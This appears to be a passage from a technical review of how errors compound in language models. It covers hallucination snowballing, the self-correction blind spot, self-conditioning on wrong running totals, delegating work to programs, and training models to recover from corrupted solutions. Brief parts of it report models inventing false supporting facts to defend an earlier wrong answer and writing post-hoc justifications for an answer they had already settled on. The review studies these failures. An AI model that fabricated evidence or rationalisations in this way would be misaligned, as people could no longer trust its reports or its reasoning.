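Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not fully prove that the first answer caused the false claim. The new session removes the wrong answer, but it also makes the task easier, because checking a given factor is simpler than finding one. Someone who doesn't know how to factor 9677 might guess 13 and discover that it fails only when they check it. A stricter test would keep the same question and change only the first word of the model's answer.

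A model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for this commitment in questions that contain a hint. It uses probes on the model's internal activity, just before the reasoning starts, to predict whether the model will justify the hinted answer. If the model has already settled on an answer, asking it to reason first may only make it write the justification before the answer.

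Snowballing also seems to occur in long factual answers, where the model does not start with yes or no. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked such answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes, claim by claim. In answers from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In answers from the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely.

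Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster is true only in relative terms. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying these by the two ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model did better even right after a mistake. Neighbouring claims are also usually about the same subject, so both may be wrong because the model knows little about it. Chakrabarti found the same effect among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

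An intervention gives stronger evidence that early choices matter. While a model was writing, Chakrabarti compared its word probabilities with a stronger model's. Where the two differed sharply, the software lowered the probability of the words with the most unusual disagreement. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models.

### The self-correction blind spot

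The new session in Zhang and colleagues' experiment changes several things at once. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varied only one of them, who appears to have made the error. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

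Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. The *self-correction blind spot* compares accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A drop from 80% of cases to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models that do not think before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

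Thinking models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake brought ordinary models close to this level, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For example, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model from the same company. The ordinary models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

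Tsui traces this to the examples used in training. In the usual collections for ordinary models, a typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". A typical example contains 30 such words in one collection generated by thinking models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, although almost none of them were about mathematics.

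The network also seems to represent whose text it is reading. When Tsui shifted the internal activity of two small models towards the pattern for a user's message, the models corrected more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

The effect was much smaller with natural errors. When Tsui put models' own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it only had to check one short claim, with the wrong answer removed. Breaking an answer into separate claims may therefore help more than attributing it to someone else.

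The blind spot explains why a model leaves an error uncorrected, but not why the model then produces a new error to support the first.

### Newer models

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested newer models, though not the strongest of that year. In both, the researchers prepared the false information, so the benchmarks measure how models handle an existing error, not how often models start a cascade of errors themselves.

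*PHRBENCH* (2026) adds true or false background information to 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The false information lowered the accuracy of 18 models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. It accepted the false premise in 41% of its answers, worked around it in 55% and corrected it in 4%. Its answers averaged 45 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with long written reasoning. Qwen3-235B corrected the premise most often, in 39% of its answers, but its accuracy still fell by 10.8 points.

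The paper describes a "strong-model trap", in which better models lose more accuracy, partly because they have more correct answers to lose. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4 points and the 72-billion version lost 8, but each loss was about 15% to 16% of the model's original accuracy. Of the types of false information, wrong facts about the situation in the question lowered accuracy the most, while outdated scientific theories had almost no effect.

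*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can read images by asking them six questions about a picture in a single conversation. The third question assumes something false, for example by asking why an animal is running when the picture shows no such animal. The fourth refers back to the false detail as "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from that detail. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again.

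| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 37% | 61% | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 35% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |

Errors snowballed most clearly in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell to 11% by the fifth question. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 did much better, but GPT-5 answered all of questions three to five correctly in only 23% of conversations, and Kimi K2.5 in 37%.

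The drop at the second question, before the main false premise, suggests that some questions are harder than others, so it is difficult to say how much of the later decline is due to snowballing. The recovery at the end shows more clearly that the models could still use the image after several misleading questions, but many did so reliably only when the user told them to look again.

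## How past errors make new ones likelier in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that many models keeping a running sum make new mistakes more often when their context contains more wrong totals. They call this effect self-conditioning. The mistakes don't happen because a wrong total makes the next addition harder. If the total is 10 too high, a model that keeps adding correctly will stay exactly 10 too high. The model also doesn't have to defend the wrong total, whereas GPT-4 invented factors to support its wrong claim that 9677 is composite.

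In this task, the model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out the steps.

### Scoring a step from the total the model already has

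The words and numbers in this example come from the paper's instructions to the model. The mistakes are hypothetical.

| Turn | Word and number | Correct total | Model's total | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 | correct |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt, −64 | −7 | 3 | correct, because 67 − 64 = 3 |
| 4 | cable, −32 | −39 | −28 | wrong, because 3 − 32 = −29 |
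| 5 | adult, 84 | 45 | 56 | correct, because −28 + 84 = 56 |

Only one of the five totals is right, but the model carried out three of the five steps correctly. If the researchers had compared each total with the true one, a single mistake in turn 2 would have made every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy would then fall with length even for a model that never made a second mistake. Step accuracy instead measures whether the model correctly updates the total it last wrote. This excludes inherited errors, so a fall in step accuracy means the model is making new ones.

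The method would count turn 4 as wrong even if the model had returned to the true total of −39, because 3 − 32 is −29. This matters little for most of the results, since a model that has to reply at once can hardly re-add a long list of numbers, but it matters more for thinking models.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

By the *pⁿ* rule, a model with step accuracy *p* completes *H* steps without error with probability *pᴴ*. The horizon length at a success rate *s* is the *H* for which *pᴴ* = *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

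*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a success rate of 50%, ln(0.5) is −0.693. When *p* is 0.99, ln(*p*) is −0.01005 and *H* is about 69 steps. When *p* is 0.999, *H* is about 693. Success first drops below 50% at these steps, so a model can complete 68 and 692 steps, respectively, with at least even odds. Raising the target success rate to 95% shortens the horizon at 99% step accuracy to only about 5 steps.

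When *p* is close to 1, the horizon *H* is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles it. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% extends the horizon from about 34 steps to 69, and raising it from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon to 138, although the second improvement in accuracy is half as large. Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra that LeCun used to predict failure, but they argue from it that progress on short tests can seem to slow while the length of tasks models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

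The formula depends on the same assumptions as that rule. The paper uses the formula only as an illustration, because its experiments show that step accuracy is not constant.

### Long contexts and wrong histories

The main tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing any steps. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy were the same at every step, the horizon formula would put it at no more than about 95.5%, clearly lower than its first-turn accuracy.

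When Sinha and colleagues asked only for the number that belongs to a word, or only for the sum of two numbers, the models stayed almost perfect over many turns. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the total, accuracy was higher than on the full task but still declined slowly. The difficulty seems to lie in updating a total while also looking up numbers.

Step accuracy fell as the turns went by. This could have been because the context was getting longer, since models often do worse with long contexts whatever they contain, or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was the same length in every version.

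Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. This is much stronger evidence for self-conditioning than a count of errors in ordinary runs, because the researchers changed only the earlier answers.

Larger models could keep going for more turns, and when the history contained only correct answers, their accuracy at turn 100 improved steadily with size. Very large models that answer without thinking first, such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at that turn, but they too became less accurate when the history contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with size, though a small model that already fails with a correct history has less accuracy to lose.

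One proposed explanation is that past errors make new ones more likely through the same ability that lets models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. A language model continues its context in the most likely way. Correct answers in the context make another correct answer likely, so errors may make another error likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

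An earlier test of "incorrectness cascades" fits this account. GPT-3.5 completed sentences such as "Apples are (red/blue)" after a history that attributed up to ten wrong answers to it. One or two wrong answers made little difference, but after ten, the model chose the wrong word about 70% of the time under most instructions. When told to be consistent with its previous answers, it chose the wrong word more than 90% of the time after only four wrong answers. Telling the model that it was superintelligent had no measurable effect. Since every answer in the history was wrong, the model may have treated them as examples of what the user wanted. That explanation is less convincing for a running sum in which only some of the earlier totals are wrong.

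Later work has found both effects outside arithmetic. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy in long answers fell as the text grew, even when the share of correct earlier statements stayed the same. Changing the correctness of the earlier text also changed the accuracy of what followed. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), a study of ten models, accuracy fell as the context held more wrong answers, even when those answers were chosen at random. The models also became more likely to repeat them.

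Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using a collection of failed attempts by AI agents with notes on what went wrong. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resemble self-conditioning. They base this on notes that describe an agent repeating its mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, so these percentages are best read as rough upper estimates.

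### Why thinking models were unaffected

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps in an ordinary chain of thought did worse as more of their earlier answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right result, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The second is that the software deletes the thinking text from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh with only its earlier answers in context. The thinking texts that the researchers inspected did not refer back to those answers.

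That last observation raises a question about the scoring. To get a new total, a model must either add to its previous total or sum all the words so far again. If the models ignored their earlier answers, they must have summed everything again, which would bring them back to the true total. But step accuracy counts such a recovery as an error when the previous answer was wrong. The paper does not reconcile this scoring with that observation. If the models did recalculate everything, their stability shows that they avoided the wrong totals, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would calculate from them.

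Thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier error. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure. The effect persisted even when the models were told about the errors or made successful checks of their own. A failed attempt contains a whole line of reasoning that a model can imitate, whereas the context in a running sum contains only a list of numbers.

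Thinking also made much longer calculations possible. In a separate test, the user sent many words in one message, and the researchers measured how many words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even the largest models could add up no more than six words.

| Thinking model (2025) | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
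| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Because the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, a network could in principle learn to add many at once. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2-by-2 matrices, which are thought to require working step by step. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps. As with the sums, thinking helped substantially.

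### One wrong value in a counter

A single wrong value does not always lead to more mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and recognise codes it had seen before. In 20 runs, the counter was right in all 8,000 lines, and a repeat on another computer gave the same result.

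Serval then added 10 to the counter once, partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. This is the pure propagated error described at the start of the section, because the model kept adding 1 correctly to a wrong value.

The contrast with the running sum has at least two possible causes. Adding 1 is far easier than looking up a number and adding it, as Serval points out, so earlier errors may have little effect on it. The histories also differed in how many errors they contained. The counter experiment introduced one jump into a history of about a hundred consistent lines, whereas Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of all the earlier answers wrong.

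The counter also failed when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. It went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one computer 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The effect on copying and adding was much smaller and might have been zero. So a value that the model carries from line to line seems easier to disrupt than a calculation whose inputs are all in the latest message.

After the planted jump, a reminder of the last valid count before each message brought the counter back to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs. Such reminders also prevented every counter error in 20 shorter runs with irrelevant text, while neutral text of the same length did not. A single reminder was less reliable: of 15 runs in which the counter had failed, five never recovered after it and four recovered but later relapsed. The model apparently follows the values in its own history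 unless something keeps contradicting them.

### Earlier errors or harder problems?

In ordinary runs, nobody controls the history, so errors can cluster for reasons other than one error causing the next. Errors clustered in the main task of *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a puzzle in which a model puts a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the row after each swap. The model made an error in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and in 8.9% of steps after a wrong one, almost three times as often.

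These must be mostly new errors, because if inherited errors counted, nearly every step after a mistake would be wrong, rather than 8.9% of them. But the comparison does not control for problem difficulty, which alone could produce the difference.

Suppose 92% of steps belong to easy problems, where each step has a 2% chance of error, and 8% belong to hard problems, where the chance is 18%. Within each problem, no error affects any other.

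- The overall error rate is 0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 18% = 3.28%.
- The chance that two neighbouring steps are both wrong is 0.92 × 0.02² + 0.08 × 0.18² = 0.296%.
- The error rate after a wrong step is therefore 0.296 / 3.28, or about 9.0%.
- The error rate after a correct step is (3.28 − 0.296) / (100 − 3.28), or about 3.1%.

These figures match the published ones almost exactly, even though they assume no self-conditioning. A wrong step is evidence that the problem is hard, and hard problems have more errors. The real distribution of difficulty may look quite different, and self-conditioning and varying difficulty may both be at work. The two can be distinguished using the rewritten histories, but not the published rates.

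Guo and colleagues themselves explain the failures mainly by depth. They argue that attention spreads out over more and more text as the working gets longer, so that the model finds it harder to retrieve the current state. In their model of GPT-4o, the error rate at step *d* is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step taken. The chance of *m* correct steps in a row is then at most

exp(−0.02 × *m* − 0.0005 × *m* × (*m* + 1)).

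The chance that every step is correct falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. The researchers fitted these numbers to the decline in final accuracy and did not measure them step by step. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% after 19 to 31 swaps, a point they call the deterministic horizon.

In the rule that Liu and colleagues propose, the error rate grows not with length itself but because every earlier error adds *c* to the basic failure rate *q*. Averaged over many runs, this gives

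*qₜ* ≈ *q* + *c* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *qₜ₋₁*).

Subtracting the same formula for step *t* − 1 gives *qₜ* − *qₜ₋₁* ≈ *c* × *qₜ₋₁*. The failure rate therefore grows by a factor of 1 + *c* at each step, so *qₜ* ≈ *q* × (1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

The paper does not fit *c*, but one value to try is 0.058, the gap between 8.9% and 3.1%. With that value and *q* at 2%, the failure rate is 3.3% at the tenth step and 32% at the fiftieth, and by the seventy-first it exceeds 100%, which is impossible. This happens mainly because the recurrence assumes that an error does as much harm 50 steps later as it does on the next step. The figures for neighbouring steps give no evidence for that assumption, and some of the gap may be due to difficulty. The recurrence shows how quickly errors could multiply if their influence never faded, but it cannot predict when a real calculation will fail.

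### Trimming the context, checking and voting

If wrong answers in the context cause new ones, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model went without errors. Trimming works especially well for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a long proof or a word problem may need a value from much earlier. Trimming also doesn't correct an error in the last total, which carries over into every later total.

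An agent's error may also exist outside the text. If an agent has written a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the figure in the spreadsheet, and the agent may no longer know to correct it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this by varying an agent's record and the lasting effect of its action separately. As the title indicates, cleaning the history can do more harm than good when the error remains.

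In each turn, Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify their previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the next number. In the early turns, this helped Gemma 3 models that used a chain of thought. But the checks filled the models' context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

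Majority voting did slightly better than a single answer but far worse than chain-of-thought reasoning. For each turn, the researchers sampled many answers from Gemma3-12B and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have needed. All the votes start from the same history, so errors in that history can bias them in the same direction. Voting can work much better when each step starts from its own short context.

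### Handing the calculation to a program

Long contexts and earlier mistakes don't affect a program that keeps the running total. Guo and colleagues argue more generally for handing such work to programs. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, models reached 17% to 42% accuracy alone and 76% to 94% with a solver, a program that searches for the shortest series of swaps. On long chains of arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 26% alone and 88% with a program, while o3-mini scored 40% alone and 94% with a program.

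| Swaps needed | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| more than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The program did better than the models alone at every length. Some errors remained because the models still had to pass the problem to the solver and copy the result back, and they sometimes got the format or the numbers wrong.

The size of the gain depends on how much the program does. In the puzzle, the solver finds the whole solution, so the model doesn't have to plan or keep track of the row. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the benefit of delegation. With a calculator that only adds two numbers, the model would still have to choose which numbers to enter, and if it entered a wrong 38, the calculator would add 15 to that. A program can break a cascade only if it keeps the intermediate values itself,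 much as the experimenter's exact reminder did for the counter.

Guo and colleagues also argue that delegation is necessary because the transformer's design causes the limit. Their evidence is that further training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 perfect solutions raised its accuracy on puzzles with more than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. One small model is weak support for such a general claim, and GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers shows that the horizon depends heavily on the task and the model. The perfect solutions also gave Llama no examples of how to continue after a mistake.

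## Whether models trained on corrupted solutions can learn to recover

In the puzzle experiment, Llama's further training used only perfect solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) instead trained a small model on grade-school solutions, some or all of which contained errors, and then tested whether reinforcement learning could undo the damage.

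*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate worked examples by making each token in them more probable. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones.

### Six ways to corrupt a solution

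To make the errors realistic, the researchers examined 601 wrong solutions by the model, OLMo-2-1B. Six kinds of error covered 93.5% of them. A program then inserted these kinds of error into correct GSM8K solutions.

In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The question is how many students are in the class.

| Corruption | First line | Second line and answer |
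|---|---|---|
| none | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 |
| calculation error | 6 × 2 = **10.41722** | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| invented number | **8** × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
| wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 **×** 2 = 72 |
| wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | **2** × 3/2 = 3 |
| added step | 6 × 2 **× 6** = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × **3** = 36 |

After each change, the program replaced the old result wherever it appeared later, recalculated the lines that used it and updated the answer. The corrupted working therefore contained one local error and the later errors it caused, and the mistake was not marked in the text.

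The researchers varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and altered either the first or the last equation. In some versions they corrupted only the working or only the final answer. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, they made 361 versions of the training data. The table shows how often at least one of two attempts at a new problem was correct.

| Examples used for supervised fine-tuning | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
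|---|---|---|
| correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| only corrupted solutions, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| none | – | 35.0% |

Before GRPO, all six kinds of corruption steadily lowered accuracy as their share grew, though invented numbers lowered it most slowly. Misra and colleagues don't report results by type after GRPO. But even the worst of the 360 corrupted versions ended only 1.83 percentage points below the uncorrupted one, so no type can have done much lasting harm.

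The low scores before GRPO don't necessarily mean that the model had lost the ability to calculate. The largest drop came from training on solutions with correct working and a wrong final answer. A model can imitate those by solving the problem correctly and then writing a different number at the end, and the scoring counted only that number. If the model did this, GRPO would mainly have to train it to stop changing the final number.

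A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored 69.3% after GRPO, higher than a model fine-tuned on thousands of correct solutions. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the layout of a solution and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. But a model fine-tuned on eight examples with correct sums scored only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why training on false sums should work better than training on true ones, so part of this difference may be chance variation between training runs.

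The experiment shows that a small model can regain its accuracy after bad training. It doesn't show whether the model can return to a correct value after writing a wrong one, because the researchers planted no errors in the solutions during testing. The model may have learned through GRPO to avoid mistakes without learning to correct them.

### Why recovery may have to be learned

A model in use continues from its own text instead of text that someone else wrote, so its context may contain mistakes unlike any in the training data. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch *exposure bias*. Many models recover from planted errors without special training, so ordinary training must teach some recovery, but it may prepare them poorly for their own errors.

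The same problem occurs in robotics. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving. The car gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because the system's training included little about returning to the middle. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

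Learning to copy an expert's actions is called *imitation learning*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly errors can compound in it. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step in situations that the expert would encounter. If a task has *T* steps and each can cost at most 1, then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *T*² × *ε*.

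The bound grows with the square of *T* because an early mistake can spoil every later step. A mistake at step 1 can add as much as *T* to the total cost, one at step 2 as much as *T* − 1, and so on. If each occurs with probability *ε*, the expected total is at most *ε* × *T* × (*T* + 1) / 2, which is within the bound of *ε* × *T*². With *ε* at 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps.

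Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that training on the learner's own states can reduce this growth. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, adds these answers to the training data and trains the learner again. If *ε* is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most

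*u* × *T* × *ε*,

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* at 5 and *ε* at 0.1%, this is 0.5 over 100 steps, and it only doubles when the number of steps doubles.

The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. In the carry experiment's rigid multiplication format, a wrong carry can make the product wrong even if all later arithmetic is correct, because the format has no place for a correction. There *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic in *T* again. If the expert can write a correction such as "wait, that should be 36", *u* can be small.

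Language-model developers use a similar method called on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes the text and a stronger one supplies a target for each token. The stronger model may also have trouble with flawed text that it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls this a "reversed exposure bias". As evidence, it reports that the stronger model was consistently less confident in the small model's tokens than the small model was. But lower confidence may also mean the stronger model correctly favored a different token.

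### Training on errors with corrections

An approach that needs fewer resources is to put mistakes and their corrections into the training text. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial grade-school problems. Each step of a solution had a set probability of being preceded by a false start and a marker that cancelled it. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free solutions to 94% when the probability was 50%, with both models trained on the same amount of text.

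Training on so many errors didn't lead the models to make many themselves. When 20% was the rate of false starts in the training data, they cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Ye and colleagues also found that detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. Software that detected bad steps from the model's internal activity and made it try again raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Training a small set of extra parameters on corrected errors after the initial training didn't improve accuracy significantly, but retraining the whole model on a large amount of such data did.

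In these false starts, the solution names a quantity that cannot be calculated yet, and the marker comes before any value. The model therefore learns to abandon a bad plan, which may be easier than rejecting a wrong number it has already written.

Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In 20% of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error. They then compared how often the models recognised these planted errors with how often they recognised natural ones, made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

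| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Models often failed to fix errors they had detected. Qwen corrected 99% of planted multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones, and it sometimes identified a wrong step and then repeated it. Overall accuracy improved by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication, while on Sudoku it improved by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

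Unrealistic errors cannot easily explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 natural ones in multiplication, the artificial errors included exact matches for at least 95% of the natural ones. The two kinds differed in where they occurred, because the program, as in other tests with planted errors, also put errors in steps that the model could easily redo. The researchers conclude that training has to match the situations in which a model actually errs.

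### Reinforcement learning for self-correction

Reinforcement learning comes closer to this because the model learns from text it writes itself. In an early example, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model answered competition mathematics problems and then tried each one again. Training raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%. It also reduced how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, from 15.8% to 1.4%, so much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers alone.

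More recent experiments train a model by starting it partway through a faulty solution and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen3-4B with one planted error per solution. The model solved 24% of new problems that began with an error, compared with 19% after the same training without planted errors. Both versions solved 41% of ordinary problems. Each test had only 100 problems, so the five-problem difference could be chance.

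In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue from partway through its own failed solutions. They had a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt each of 7,500 problems 128 times and selected 2,147 that it got wrong between one and seven times. For each, they took one failed solution and cut it off where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to 50%.

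The choice of 50% follows from how GRPO scores an answer:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If every answer in a group is right, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of *p*, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), which is 0.22 at 95% and peaks at 0.5 when the success rate is 50%. Starting from a failed solution makes an easy problem more useful for training because it lowers the success rate.

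Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, whereas training the model to solve the same problems from the beginning gave only 40.7%. In direct tests of recovery, Kim and colleagues found that the model did better after misleading beginnings than it had before training. But it gained slightly less from correct ones, probably because it had become more likely to abandon the reasoning it was given. Training on new problems of medium difficulty raised average accuracy almost as much, to 44.0%, so better recovery may not be the main reason for the improvement.

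Another model's errors are sometimes better training material than a model's own. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained larger models to continue from the wrong solutions of a much weaker one. After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 42.2% on mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO.

| How the training solutions began | Average score |
|---|---|
| from the question alone | 39.6% |
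| with a weaker model's errors | 42.2% |
| with the model's own earlier errors | 40.7% |
| with random tokens | 40.5% |
| with a weaker model's correct steps | 36.6% |

The model's own errors were the hardest to overcome at first but lost most of their effect as it improved. This may be why they helped less here, and why Kim and colleagues improved results further by collecting new failures partway through training. Random tokens helped almost as much as these errors, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from practice with difficult starting points in general.

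Thinking models, whose accuracy on running sums held up when earlier totals were wrong, also get much of their training from reinforcement learning. But it can only reward corrections that the model sometimes makes. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training with GRPO did not get models to correct themselves in Korean if they could not reason well enough in that language.

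### What the quadratic bound can explain

The *T*² × *ε* bound is a worst case, and real tasks can stay far below it. It also doesn't distinguish between carrying an error forward and making new ones. Suppose a model has to write 0 and 1 alternately and looks only at the last digit. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip restores the pattern. The expected number of wrong digits is

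*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4*ε*) + 1/2,

a formula that Ross and colleagues cite to show that quadratic growth can really occur. With *ε* at 0.1% and 100 steps, it gives about 4.7 wrong digits, compared with 0.1 if the model always saw the correct previous digit. Yet its step accuracy is 99.9% throughout, so there is no self-conditioning.

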